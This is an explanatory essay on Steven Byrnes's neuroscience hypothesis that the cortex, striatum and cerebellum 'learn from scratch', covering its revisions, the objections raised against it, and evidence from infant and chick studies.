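# Steven Byrnes's "Blank-Slate Neocortex" and "Learning from Scratch"

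## What Byrnes meant by a "blank-slate neocortex"

The "blank-slate neocortex" is the hypothesis that the human neocortex starts out with no useful content and has to learn everything it does. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain that does most of what people call thinking. According to the hypothesis, smaller and older structures underneath it supply the instincts. Steven Byrnes developed the idea in blog posts from 2019 to 2021, and since 2022 he has defended a revised version called "learning from scratch".

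Byrnes trained as a physicist and worked at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory in the Boston area, from 2015 to 2021. Since March 2021 he has worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), first on grants and now at the Astera Institute. He therefore wrote the early posts as an outsider teaching himself neuroscience in his free time, and he has since attached corrections to the main ones.

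Byrnes first used the phrase in 2019, in the title of a post about human instincts and symbol grounding. It appeared again in September 2020 as the third of seven principles in *My computational framework for the brain*, a summary of his ideas. The later post states the claim more clearly, but the 2019 post addresses the most obvious objection, that people plainly have instincts.

### Some anatomy, and what random initialization means

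The cortex is a sheet of neurons around the outside of the brain. In mammals most of it is neocortex, also called isocortex, which has six layers. The hippocampus, which stores memories of places and events, belongs to an older kind of cortex with fewer layers. The striatum lies beneath the sheet, takes input from across the cortex and helps to select actions. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, a chapter he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes puts the cortex and striatum together at about 80 percent of the brain's volume. The cerebellum, which sits under the back of the cortex and is best known for coordinating movement, makes up roughly another tenth, but its tiny granule cells account for more than half of all the neurons in the brain.

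That leaves little room for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which perform most of the brain's innate functions in Byrnes's account. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst and hormones, among other things. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and keeps an animal breathing. It also has a visual system separate from the one in the cortex. Byrnes's favorite example is a circuit in the mouse brainstem that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run.

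Byrnes compares the neocortex to an artificial neural network, which consists of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers decide how to connect the units and write the rule for adjusting the weights, but they usually start the weights at random values. At that point, a network meant for labeling photographs produces useless labels. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, and the labels gradually come out right. The untrained network has a structure that makes some patterns easier to learn than others (researchers call this an inductive bias), but it contains no information about photographs. Byrnes thinks a neocortex that has not yet learned anything is in the same condition.

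### One algorithm for the whole cortex

Byrnes first tied the blank slate to an older hypothesis, known as cortical uniformity, that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle gave this hypothesis its classic form in 1978, when he wrote that there was "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". He thought an area handles movement or vision because of what it connects to. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the research behind this idea, Mountcastle relied on cell counts that found about 110 neurons in a narrow cylinder of tissue almost anywhere in the cortex. He also cited studies of development, in which young neurons migrate outward along guide fibers and form vertical bands. From this evidence he inferred a repeating unit, the cortical column, that processes its input in the same way everywhere.

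Jeff Hawkins, who went on to lead brain research at the company Numenta, took up this idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* and described it as a common algorithm. The Information Philosopher's online entry *Vernon Mountcastle* fairly objects that Mountcastle spoke of a similar processing function, and that "algorithm" was Hawkins's word. Hawkins's own group conceded in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* that the idea remains controversial partly because nobody has identified what a column computes. Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019) proposed a candidate in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*. They suggested that every column contains something like grid cells, the neurons that track an animal's location, and uses them to learn the structure of objects.

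Byrnes called the idea "common cortical algorithm" theory, a term he took from Hawkins. He asked readers to imagine a large mass of general-purpose tissue that does vision when it receives visual signals and motor control when it is connected to the motor pathways. In 2019 he described this tissue as about 150,000 copies of Mountcastle's column, but most neuroscientists today would dispute that the cortex consists of uniform columns. His 2020 version requires only that all parts of the neocortex run the same generic learning algorithm in parallel, which a cortex without neat columns could still do.

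He attached two caveats. The first is that hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm that are fixed from outside, can vary by region. Neuron types come in different densities, and areas differ in how readily they form new connections and at what age. Byrnes thinks any learning algorithm would need this variation. If you have seen A, then B, then C ten times in a row, you will expect C after the next AB. Whether you should have expected it after only two times, or should still expect it after 72 times followed by two exceptions, depends on how regular and how stable the patterns are, which presumably differs between low-level vision and moving a hand. So if someone ran motor nerves out of visual cortex, Byrnes would expect the tissue to control muscles, but less well than motor cortex does.

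His other caveat is that the genome roughly specifies which regions connect to which, so that signals worth relating end up in the same place. For example, commands to the toes start out near the signals that report where the toes are. Learning then edits the connections. Byrnes said in 2019 that he did not know whether this initial wiring diagram had tens of connections or millions, or whether a brain with a random one would work at all. He guessed that it contributed little to human intelligence, in part because infants who lose a piece of neocortex often recover.

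### The argument with Gary Marcus

Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) noted in *The atoms of neural computation* that after almost four decades, neuroscientists still had not agreed on whether the cortex has a single repeated circuit. In a companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, they suggested that it might instead contain a variety of building blocks. Sensory areas could specialize in recognizing patterns, prefrontal cortex in holding and combining items in memory, and motor cortex in sequences. They offered a table of ten such computations, which they called preliminary.

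Byrnes thought the table was their most serious challenge, and he went through it line by line in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (Byrnes, 2020). His replies depend on a sketch of what the common algorithm does. It builds many small "generative models", each of which predicts that certain inputs, or certain other models, will be active or inactive. Models can combine, as when one for "purple" and one for "jar" form "purple jar". The algorithm keeps the combinations that predict well.

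Several of the ten computations fit this sketch fairly easily. Marcus and colleagues themselves listed gain control and the routing of information as common to many cortical areas, so those two are not evidence of specialization. They assigned sequences to language, motor and prefrontal areas, but Byrnes answered that vision needs sequences too, since people learn what a splash looks like as easily as what a still object looks like. He attributed decision-making partly to the basal ganglia, a group of structures outside the cortex that includes the striatum. He gave only a thin answer on working memory, writing that models might simply fade slowly after use and that he had not really looked into it.

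The hard case is variable binding, which means tying a placeholder, such as the subject of a sentence, to whatever fills it. One proposal that Marcus and colleagues describe represents the placeholder and its filler as vectors, or lists of numbers, and multiplies them: subject ⊗ dog. The same wiring yields subject ⊗ cat when the input changes. Byrnes worked through the sentence "You jump". A model for "you" predicts a noun, a model for "jump" predicts a verb, and a third model predicts a noun followed by a verb, with the noun as subject. Together, they make the sentence. This describes the finished sentence but does less to explain how one circuit can put any word into the subject slot, because the third model already contains that slot. Byrnes did say that he was no linguist and had not thought about it in depth.

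Besides the table, Marcus and colleagues cited differences between prefrontal cortex and primary visual areas. Pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons, have up to 23 times more spines (the small knobs that receive signals) in prefrontal cortex, and the mix of inhibitory neurons differs sharply. Marcus and colleagues also questioned the best-known experiments in favor of uniformity, in which Mriganka Sur and collaborators redirected visual input into the auditory cortex of animals and found that it could process that input. The rewired cortex kept some of its auditory character and processed visual input imperfectly. The visual and auditory areas involved are both primary sensory areas, which might well resemble each other, and by 2014 nobody seemed to have published a successful attempt to send visual input to prefrontal cortex.

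Byrnes would call the cell differences hyperparameters, and he may be right, but he could say the same of nearly any difference an anatomist could find. A region with an entirely different kind of learning rule would count against him. But some months after the 2019 post, he told a reader that if some patch of neocortex turned out to do a different sort of computation, he would stop counting it as neocortex for his purposes. In the same reply he gave a better argument. If regions did very different jobs with different machinery, they should have become visibly different over millions of years of evolution, yet they still look much alike. But on Marcus and colleagues' account, molecular cues could steer the last stretch of local wiring differently in each area while the overall layout stayed the same.

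The exchange did not change Byrnes's mind, though he was not certain he was right. Much later, he added a warning at the top of the post, saying that he wrote it early in his self-education and that it contained mistakes and confusions. He still believes in cortical uniformity, however.

### The claim as he put it in 2020

Byrnes used "blank slate" to mean that the neocortex starts with no knowledge, which is a separate claim from uniformity, the idea that the regions of the cortex share an algorithm. In *My computational framework for the brain*, he wrote that the neocortex, like a machine-learning model with random weights, cannot make a single correct prediction or do anything useful until it has learned to from earlier inputs, outputs and rewards. He extended the claim to the cerebellum and to the rest of the telencephalon, the large forward division of the brain that includes the striatum,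 but exempted the "subcortex", by which he meant chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Byrnes suggested a gentler wording for neuroscientists, which was that the neocortex is an elaborate memory system, built to store particular kinds of patterns and their relationships and to answer complicated queries about them. A memory system doesn't help an animal until it has stored something. The comparison with machine learning does not mean that the cortex works like today's AI. Many different algorithms can start from a blank slate, and Byrnes did not think the cortex used a currently popular one.

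Byrnes was confident mostly because of how he thought the algorithm works. He favored a theory, drawn from Hawkins, in which signals entering the neocortex first pass through a partly random recoding step. If the code is random, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent what, so it cannot encode ready-made knowledge that refers to them. He also pointed out that people learn concepts evolution never prepared them for, such as the parts of a rocket engine. He saw little reason to suppose that a cortex able to learn those from scratch does anything else.

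The rocket engine example is weaker evidence than he wanted, because a system can learn new concepts and still start with a few built in, as a trained network does when it is trained further on something new. The argument from random recoding is stronger, but only as strong as the theory behind it. His remaining reason was that he had gone through a list of universal human instincts, and read about the abilities of newborns, and found nothing that a blank-slate neocortex ruled out. How strong this evidence is depends on how good his explanations of the instincts are.

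### Where instincts could come from

Byrnes has said that the existence of human instincts kept him from taking the common algorithm seriously at first. The psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate* ends with a long list of traits that the anthropologist Donald Brown found in every human culture. If the neocortex holds no innate concepts, something else has to produce these traits, and the structures beneath it would have to do so without a world-model, a learned body of knowledge about how things are.

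In Byrnes's example, Alice got two cookies and he got one, and he feels that this is unfair. His neocortex has no built-in concept of unfairness. It represents the situation as an arbitrary pattern of activity (he called it pattern 7482943) that formed because of what he happened to learn. Below the neocortex there may be an innate circuit for indignation, but that circuit doesn't represent cookies. The genome can't connect the pattern to the circuit, because the pattern didn't exist when the genome laid out the circuit.

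Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2014 critique, has since become sympathetic to Byrnes's work. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, he calls the difficulty a version of the symbol grounding problem, cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world. Byrnes's interest in it was practical, because a programmer who wants an AI to care about something faces the same problem as the genome, since the AI's concepts are also learned and unlabeled.

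The 2019 post offers seven possible solutions to this problem, though Byrnes did not regard them as a complete answer. Some instincts don't involve learned concepts. For example, he supposed that sweetness is pleasant because the nerves from the taste buds branch, with one branch going to the cortex and another straight to innate circuits that make the taste feel good.

Other universals may not be instincts. Preschoolers say that a dog altered to look like a cat is still a dog, but that a toy boat cut into the shape of a car is now a car. Pinker treats this as part of an intuitive biology. Byrnes thought it could arise because all children have the same learning algorithm and see the same sorts of plants and animals, and so end up with similar models. People everywhere know about fire simply because they learn about it from each other.

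In the remaining cases, an innate reaction does have to be linked to a learned concept, and Byrnes explained these mostly by innate signals that train the neocortex. A liking for chocolate, for example, is learned. The genome supplies only the innate response to sweetness, which chocolate triggers. The neocortex learns to predict that response and associates the prediction with the concept of chocolate.

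Learning to recognize faces requires more elaborate guidance from outside the cortex. In the psychologist Mark Johnson's "two-process" theory, the superior colliculus, the visual center of the brainstem, detects three blobs placed like two eyes and a mouth in a blurry version of the scene. It then directs the cortex's attention there, and over time the cortex learns what faces look like. Johnson based this partly on the finding that newborns look as eagerly at three blobs as at a face, while babies a few months older prefer the face. Byrnes suggested that fear of snakes and interest in speech might develop in the same way.

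Timing can narrow things down further. During a short period after hatching, a chick attaches itself to the most conspicuous moving object it sees, which is its mother in nature but can be a box in a laboratory. The genome therefore has to specify only the period and a crude test for movement, rather than a mother, and research on chicks supports this combination. Byrnes saw a human parallel in the sexual aversion that tends to develop between people raised together as small children.

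These mechanisms don't explain jealousy over someone else's cookies. Sweetness has a sensor and a face has a rough outline, but no sense organ detects a slight. Byrnes also ruled out a teaching signal that depends on faces and voices, because as far as he knew people who are both deaf and blind have the normal range of social emotions. He instead proposed a mechanism that he labeled "wild speculation". In this proposal, a baby's neocortex first learns to predict the baby's own emotions, and in doing so forms two-way connections with the innate circuits that produce them. Later it finds that the same model works for predicting other people. When I think of Alice enjoying her cookies, I therefore use a model already connected to my own emotional circuits. Those circuits receive one signal that something good is coming to me and another that something better is coming to her, and the combination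 triggers jealousy. The jealousy then serves as a new teaching signal, from which the neocortex gradually builds a concept of fairness.

The circuits must distinguish a person's own anger from their thought of someone else's anger, or empathy would be indistinguishable from feeling the emotion oneself. Byrnes listed this as a step but did not explain how it happens, writing only that the brain "somehow" learns it.

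Byrnes treated language separately because groups of children have invented grammatical languages that no adult taught them, such as Nicaraguan Sign Language. He guessed that people have an innate pull toward speech sounds, and perhaps special hyperparameters in the language areas. He also suggested that languages may have the grammar they do because people can only learn and pass on languages that suit the cortical algorithm.

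One of his later corrections affects the whole list. Throughout the 2019 post, he placed the innate emotional circuits in the amygdala, a cluster deep in the brain that textbooks associate with fear. He has since said that he should have written "hypothalamus and brainstem" every time, and he has reclassified the amygdala as one of the parts of the brain that have to learn.

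## How "blank slate" became "learning from scratch"

Byrnes gave up the phrase "blank slate" in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (June 2021), a post about the brain chemical dopamine. He wrote that the phrase had probably been "confusing and clickbaity", and tried out "learning-from-scratch-ism" instead. He settled on "learning from scratch" in February 2022, when he gave the idea its own chapter in an online introduction to the safety of brain-like AGI, meaning AI that would use the main algorithmic ingredients of human intelligence. He has revised the chapter several times since.

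### The definition

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its signals at first help the animal survive and reproduce no more often than random signals would, and it becomes useful only by learning within the animal's lifetime. He compares it to a neural network that starts with random weights and to a blank flash drive, which contains nothing useful until someone writes to it.

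The flash drive qualifies, despite having neither random weights nor a clever way of learning, because the definition concerns only whether something is useful yet. Byrnes's picture of the brain is closer to the network. In the next chapter, *Two subsystems* (2022), he describes billions or trillions of adjustable parameters, which most people take to be the strengths of synapses, and says that they start at random values. The first output of such a system might just make the animal twitch. "Chance" is harder to define here than for a network that sorts photographs into ten categories, where a guess is right one time in ten, and Byrnes gives no comparable baseline for a cortex.

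Byrnes's 2020 wording was stricter in one respect. It said that an untrained neocortex could not make a single correct prediction, whereas the current definition is about whether the neocortex's output helps the animal. Suppose that some neurons in a newborn's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles before any learning. This small piece of built-in knowledge about vision would fit badly with the 2020 wording, but it would be compatible with the current definition as long as the cortex was not yet using those responses to do anything for the baby. It would still fit badly with his statement that the parameters start at random values, so the definition is looser than the theory he attaches to it.

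Much can be innate under this definition. The genome can supply learning rules, which change the connections between neurons depending on what is happening, and inference rules, which turn the current input and what the system has already learned into an output. It can also supply the architecture, or large-scale wiring, and the hyperparameters. Byrnes adds that hyperparameters can change, so a region may learn quickly during a sensitive period in childhood and slowly afterward. Chemicals such as acetylcholine may also adjust a region's settings from moment to moment.

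The old name, "blank slate", caused confusion because Byrnes's claim allows the cortex to have innate structure, and he puts no limit on how complicated that structure may be. If 50,000 parts of the cortex ran 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms, he would still say that the cortex learned from scratch. The claim therefore doesn't depend on cortical uniformity. Marcus and colleagues could be right that visual and prefrontal areas perform different computations, but that would count against the claim only if one of those areas did something useful before it had learned to.

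### Innate behavior and plasticity

People also tend to hear "learning from scratch" as taking the side of nurture against nature. Someone with a long career in neuroscience told Byrnes that asking which parts of the brain learn from scratch sounded too much like that debate, which neuroscientists had enjoyed in the 1990s and then got sick of.

Byrnes has two answers to this. First, the hypothalamus and brainstem don't learn from scratch, and they may produce any amount of instinctive behavior. Second, a system can learn from scratch without learning about the outside world. For example, a bird's brainstem might innately judge whether a song is good but contain no instructions for singing one. The bird tries out sounds, the brainstem rewards the better ones, and another part of the brain gradually learns to produce the song. Every bird of the species might end up singing the same song without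 having heard another bird, and biologists would rightly call it innate, even though the part of the brain that controls the singing learned it from scratch.

Byrnes says he made this example up, though real research inspired it. In 2016, Gadagkar and colleagues found that some dopamine neurons in the songbird brainstem send what look like rewards for song quality to the system that controls singing. Byrnes does not know how the bird judges its own singing. It may compare its song with an innate template, or with one it builds by listening to adults. In the second case, it would partly learn the song from other birds after all.

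If learning can produce innate behavior in this way, the hypothesis is harder to test than the name "blank slate" made it seem. Finding that a behavior appears in every member of a species, or that nobody taught it, is not enough to show that the cortex could do it from the start.

Learning from scratch is also confused with plasticity. Neuroscientists use "plasticity" for lasting changes in the brain, such as a synapse becoming stronger, and any system that learns from scratch has to be plastic. But Byrnes points out that almost every computer program contains values that change. A video game tracks a character's health and inventory, for instance, and nobody would call that learning. The brain has values like this too. A connection in the mouse hypothalamus (a rat's, in his summary table) strengthens when the animal wins a fight, and the animal becomes more aggressive after many wins. A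 circuit in the rat hypothalamus raises the animal's baseline appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages. Byrnes used to call these values "individual innate adjustable parameters", and since January 2026 he has called them "idiosyncratic mutable variables".

Byrnes suggests two ways to tell circuits like the fight circuit from real learning systems. A learning system may have thousands or millions of parameters that depend on its input, while the fight circuit may have only one, which is in effect a running tally. A larger learning system would also probably work better after training, whereas it's hard to say what a larger tally would be. The biochemistry doesn't help distinguish them, because the same kind of change at a synapse could serve either purpose.

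Byrnes counts the adjustable maps in the superior colliculus, the brainstem's visual center, as a mutable variable, although they look like a case in between. The superior colliculus keeps its separate maps for sight, sound and eye movements aligned so that an animal turns to look in exactly the right direction when it hears a noise. If the animal wears prism glasses, the maps adjust. Byrnes guesses that this might take about eight parameters, because stretching and shifting a map in two directions takes four numbers, and two of the maps have to match the third. He allows for a gray area in principle, but says that every real example he has come across falls clearly on one side.

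The definition of learning from scratch seems a more reliable guide than counting parameters. A mouse that has never won a fight already has a sensible level of aggression, so the circuit that keeps a tally of its wins is useful even when the tally is zero, whereas a hippocampus with no memories in it is not useful.

### Redrawing the boundary

In 2020 Byrnes divided the brain into "neocortex" and "subcortex". The labels were awkward because he grouped the hippocampus and parts of the basal ganglia and cerebellum with the neocortex. The amygdala was a bigger problem, because he wrote in *My computational framework for the brain* that the rest of the telencephalon was a blank slate too, but later in the post listed the amygdala, which is part of the telencephalon, among the structures that are not.

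After reading about the work of the neuroanatomist Larry Swanson, Byrnes used his 2021 dopamine post to resolve the contradiction. Swanson divided the telencephalon into the cortex, the striatum and a group of structures called the pallidum. Signals travel in parallel loops from the cortex to the striatum, then to the pallidum, and back to the cortex through the thalamus, a hub in the middle of the brain. In this scheme, part of the amygdala resembles cortex and another part resembles striatum. Byrnes already believed that the neocortex, hippocampus and striatum learned from scratch, so he decided ("Oh what the hell") to assume the same of the whole telencephalon.

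With the cerebellum, this came to as much as 96 percent of the human brain by volume. Byrnes admitted that he had not looked into the evidence much and called the idea a working assumption. He wondered whether 96 percent was too low, since he thought the brain could hold something like 10,000 times as much information as the genome. That difference is a good reason to doubt that the genome specifies every connection, but the genome could still specify a few useful ones in the cortex, with the rest learned.

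In the 2022 chapters, Byrnes named the two parts of the brain for their functions rather than their anatomy. The Learning Subsystem is everything that learns from scratch. The Steering Subsystem is everything else, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it sends training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

In July 2024 Byrnes retracted part of his claim. He had come to think that parts of the pallidum are basically an extension of a brainstem system that controls arousal, and that other parts could be included or excluded depending on where one draws the boundaries of the learning algorithms. He also removed the thalamus, which in his view helps run the cortex's algorithm but also does other things. His estimate fell from 96 percent to more than 90 percent. His figures for the cortex, striatum and cerebellum add up to about 90 percent, so whether the total exceeds 90 depends on rounding.

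The Learning Subsystem now consists of the whole cortex, the cerebellum and an "extended" striatum that includes the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. The amygdala is split between the cortex and the striatum. The Steering Subsystem includes the hypothalamus, the brainstem, parts of the pallidum and a few small structures such as the habenula and the pineal gland. Byrnes expects minor exceptions, such as the olfactory bulb, which develops as part of the cortex but supposedly works like part of the thalamus.

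The border is also somewhat flexible. When a reader asked whether curiosity might come from the way the telencephalon is organized, Byrnes replied that if a connection from the telencephalon to the brainstem does something specific and important, it is "a little bit arbitrary" which of the two it belongs to. In the cases he had seen, it made more sense to count the circuit with the brainstem and hypothalamus. The risk is that if every innate circuit near the border is assigned to the Steering Subsystem, the Learning Subsystem learns from scratch by definition. The claim still has content because Byrnes has committed to large, recognizable pieces of anatomy, so he could not easily reassign a useful innate circuit in the middle of the visual cortex.

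Some of his other revisions changed only the wording. In July 2024, he mostly replaced "neocortex" with "isocortex", partly to avoid sounding like popular books about an "old brain" and a "new brain". Moving the amygdala changed his claim, because he could no longer use it to explain an innate emotional reaction.

Byrnes's treatment of uniformity changed mostly in emphasis. In a December 2021 comment on the 2020 post, he wrote that he now talked much more about learning from scratch because he considered it central to understanding the brain and to AI safety, and uniformity much less so. He still believed in uniformity, at least in the weak sense that someone who completely understood one part of the cortex would be well on the way to understanding the rest. In 2021 he thought "uniformity" was too strong a word for what the neocortex shares with older cortex such as the hippocampus, and preferred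 "family resemblance", but he extends uniformity to the entire cortex in his current chapter.

### When does a brain start from scratch?

Jan, a reader with training in neuroscience, raised the hardest questions about the definition in the comments on the 2022 chapter. An engineer can point to the moment when a network receives its random weights, but it isn't obvious when the equivalent happens in a brain. Jan's candidates were the formation of the neural tube (the embryonic precursor of the brain and spinal cord), the first synapses, the pruning of surplus synapses, birth and college graduation. Growth and learning happen at the same time, and neural activity and wiring change each other, so Jan thought it was a matter of taste whether to call a particular change "initialization" or "refinement".

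Byrnes answered by imagining that someone eventually writes a program that does the same useful computations as the neocortex, for the same reason. He asked whether that program might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. He argued that a good explanation of how the cortex learns language would describe algorithmic principles, such as how it searches among possibilities or breaks down a sentence, and would not mention synapses or stages of development.

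Jan agreed that such a program was conceivable, but still doubted that the real cortex keeps its innate information out of its initial weights. Jan also thought Byrnes had skipped a step, because someone who proposes an abstract system has to show that it can do what the mind does and then match its components to the brain. This criticism is fair, because a program that started from random weights and ended up thinking like a person would show that learning from scratch is enough for human intelligence, but not that the brain learns that way. Byrnes's account of instincts depends on what the brain does. His condition that the program must work "for the exact same reason" would make the program evidence about the brain, but only someone who already knew how the cortex works could tell whether the program met that condition.

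Jan then described a learning rule whose first step sets every weight to the value appropriate for an adult brain. Technically, the system starts out useless and a learning rule makes it useful, although the genome has supplied all the information. If the definition allows this, it is unclear what Byrnes gains by keeping innate information out of the initial weights.

Byrnes had already argued that innate biases are compatible with learning from scratch. A convolutional network, for example, is built to detect local patterns anywhere in an image, yet it starts with random weights. That argument doesn't answer Jan's example, from the last comment of their exchange, of a learning rule that writes in the same values whatever happens. But the chapter suggests an answer, because Byrnes describes learning rules as changing neurons in a "situation-dependent way", and Jan's rule doesn't depend on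 the situation. A better reason to exclude the rule is that Byrnes uses learning from scratch to argue that the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent which concept, and Jan's rule would require the genome to do that.

Milder versions are harder to classify. A rule might produce nearly the same wiring in every individual from only a little input of a kind that every animal gets. Byrnes does not say how much the result has to depend on experience before it counts as learning.

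The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has proposed that the young brain generates a large stock of activity patterns by itself, before any experience, like a dictionary of nonsense words, and that experience then matches some of them to events. Byrnes thinks this is compatible with learning from scratch, because the patterns don't help the animal until that matching happens. Similarly, a large random network contains some pieces that happen to be useful, and training can pick them out.

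Learning from scratch can begin in the womb. Byrnes often writes that the cortex is useless at birth, but he adds in a footnote that this is an oversimplification, because a fetus can already learn from sounds, its own movements and signals from inside its body. The visual cortex might also practice on retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. Jan pointed out that in animals with no visual experience, neurons in the visual cortex already respond to edges at particular angles, and Byrnes asked whether this was true even without retinal waves. If the waves are responsible, the cortex still learned from scratch, using training data that the animal's own body produced. A newborn's abilities therefore count against the hypothesis only if the cortex produces them and could not have learned them before birth.

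## Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Byrnes is "quite confident" that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* gives four reasons, and the one that persuades him most is his own experience working with the hypothesis. For years he has assumed that it is true and tried to explain facts about the brain and behavior under that assumption, which rules out a great many explanations. If the hypothesis were false, he reasons, he would probably have hit a dead end quickly, but he has kept finding explanations that he considers elegant. He calls this evidence rather than proof, and he accepts that an ability nobody could explain in this way would suggest that he is wrong.

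The problem is that Byrnes both invents the explanations and judges them. He replies that his assumptions constrain him, and they do stop him from solving a problem by placing a ready-made concept in the cortex. But he can still assign any innate behavior to the brainstem or hypothalamus and give the cortex whatever innate training signals it needs. Some of his explanations, such as the one for jealousy, are also guesses. His track record gives him good reason to keep going, but other people need evidence from tests that could have gone against him.

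### What newborns can do

Newborns ought to provide such evidence, because anything useful they do that they didn't learn in the womb must come from outside the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks this behavior does come from outside it. He relies on Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* that the cortex does not control movement at birth.

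In adults, neurons in the primary motor cortex fire before a movement, and electrical stimulation there makes the body move. In rats, stimulation produces no movement until about 25 days after birth, although the motor cortex connects to the spinal cord within days of birth. Until then, its neurons fire after a movement, in response to the sensation of moving. In kittens younger than 60 days, stimulation produces movement at only 5 percent of the sites tested, compared with about 67 percent a few weeks later. The brainstem can produce movement much sooner. Stimulating the red nucleus, a motor center in the midbrain, moves the limbs of a week-old rat.

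The human evidence is less direct. A stroke in an adult's cortex often causes immediate paralysis, but after a similar stroke around birth, the disability typically doesn't appear for at least six months. Blumberg and Adolph use the growth of connections and electrical recordings to estimate that the cortex begins to control eye movements between three and six months of age. This matters because many studies test what young babies know by measuring where the babies look.

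When critics complained that the argument rested on rodents, Blumberg and Adolph added data from macaques in their reply, *Infant action and cognition* (2023). They admitted there that they had found no study in any species that stimulated the cortex to test when it gains control of the eyes. Their original article had said that magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex makes newborns move, but the reply said that it triggers electrical activity in the arm muscles without producing movement.

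In *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023) propose that the cortex's influence may start out weak and grow steadily over the first year. They point out that the infant cortex is already organized much like an adult's, and that adults also use cortical and subcortical regions together. They concede that their proposal goes beyond the existing data, and they say the same of Blumberg and Adolph's.

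Even if Blumberg and Adolph are right, their evidence only partly supports Byrnes. A cortex that can't move anything can't produce useful behavior, so it meets his definition at birth, but it could still contain innate knowledge that it can't yet express. By the time the cortex can move the eyes, the baby has been looking at things for months, so it is hard to separate what the cortex learned from what was innate.

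Byrnes suggests three checks on any claim about a newborn's abilities, and the dispute over whether newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues shows why he wants them. The first check is whether the effect is real. Some laboratories find it and others don't. Babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may simply be responding to something interesting. Byrnes became wary after finding the imitation claim stated as fact in two respected books.

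The second check is whether the baby could have learned the behavior. Byrnes calculates that a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, and learning can start before birth. The last check is to ask which part of the brain produces the behavior. For the cortex to imitate a tongue movement, signals from visual cortex would have to reach motor cortex over long connections that Blumberg and Adolph say newborns lack. They suggest the superior colliculus as a possible source instead.

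These are reasonable questions to ask of any such study, but together they make the hypothesis hard to refute with behavior alone.

### Chicks that have never seen an object disappear

Experiments on chicks give researchers more control, since they can decide everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) used this control to study whether chicks expect objects to continue to exist when out of sight. They hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised each for four days with a single virtual object, which never passed behind anything. The chicks imprinted on it, as they would on their mother. When the object later moved behind one of two screens, all eight chicks spent more time near that screen during the first minute. Seven also succeeded when a screen moved to the object,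 hid it and carried it away.

In a second experiment, researchers tried to teach chicks the opposite. Four chicks saw an object go behind one screen and reappear from behind the other thousands of times, and never saw it behave normally. In the test they still went to the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised with normal objects.

Byrnes offered three explanations for the chicks' behavior in *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, a March 2024 post he called quick and poorly researched. The chicks' learning algorithms might have a strong inductive bias toward continuous motion. The algorithms might have trained on retinal waves before the chicks hatched. Or the behavior might come from the brainstem, which was his hunch. In his sketch, the superior colliculus keeps a map of where something worth approaching is likely to be, and shifts the map as things move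 across the visual field. Such a circuit would work well only if objects don't teleport, so evolution would have built in that assumption.

Wood and colleagues favor the explanation that the learning happens before hatching. Retinal waves are compact patches of activity that travel along continuous paths, much as objects do, and the brain could learn this pattern by strengthening connections between neurons that fire in close succession. A critical period might then lock in what the chick had learned. They also cite earlier work in which chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped about had impaired object permanence. This is some evidence against Byrnes's brainstem explanation, because a circuit that doesn't learn shouldn't depend much on what the chick has seen. However, innate circuits can also need normal input to develop properly.

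None of these explanations contradicts learning from scratch. But the results don't support it much either, because Byrnes could also have explained the opposite result. If the chicks had come to expect objects to teleport, he could have said that they had learned to expect it.

Recordings from the forebrain pose a more direct challenge. For *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks* (2024), Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues raised chicks without letting them see any faces. The experimenter wore a black mask. At one week old, 43 of the 540 neurons recorded (8 percent) responded selectively to three dots arranged like two eyes and a beak. The researchers expected 3.7 percent to do so by chance. The neurons were in a higher processing area of the pallium, which Byrnes treats as the bird's cortex. The same laboratory had already reported neurons selective for number in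 *Number neurons in the nidopallium of young domestic chicks* (Kobylkov, Mayer and colleagues, 2022).

The chicks could not have learned about faces by seeing them. However, the area gets most of its visual input through the bird's version of the superior colliculus, which may detect faces, so the neurons could be responding to a signal computed elsewhere in the brain. Lesion studies fit this reading. According to *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, damage to various parts of the chick forebrain disrupts visual learning, but none of the lesions tried so far has removed the innate tendency to approach other chickens.

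In monkeys, the evidence suggests that the cortex's face areas depend on experience. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) acknowledge in *Face detection mechanisms* that animals raised without seeing faces don't develop the usual face areas. They and their colleagues suspect that months of deprivation may have damaged a system that was already there. Human newborns do show cortical activity in response to face-like patterns, and *Born Knowing*, by Vallortigara, reports it in roughly the regions adults use. Here too, the activity might begin elsewhere in the brain, and it doesn't show that the cortex is directing the baby's gaze.

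### From uniformity to learning

Byrnes also thinks that anyone who accepts cortical uniformity should accept learning from scratch. The adult cortex handles vision, language, planning and movement. If all of it runs roughly the same algorithm, learning would explain why the results differ. Engineers can train the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to produce text, images, music or robot movements by giving it different data. Byrnes writes that he can't see how uniformity would make sense without learning from scratch.

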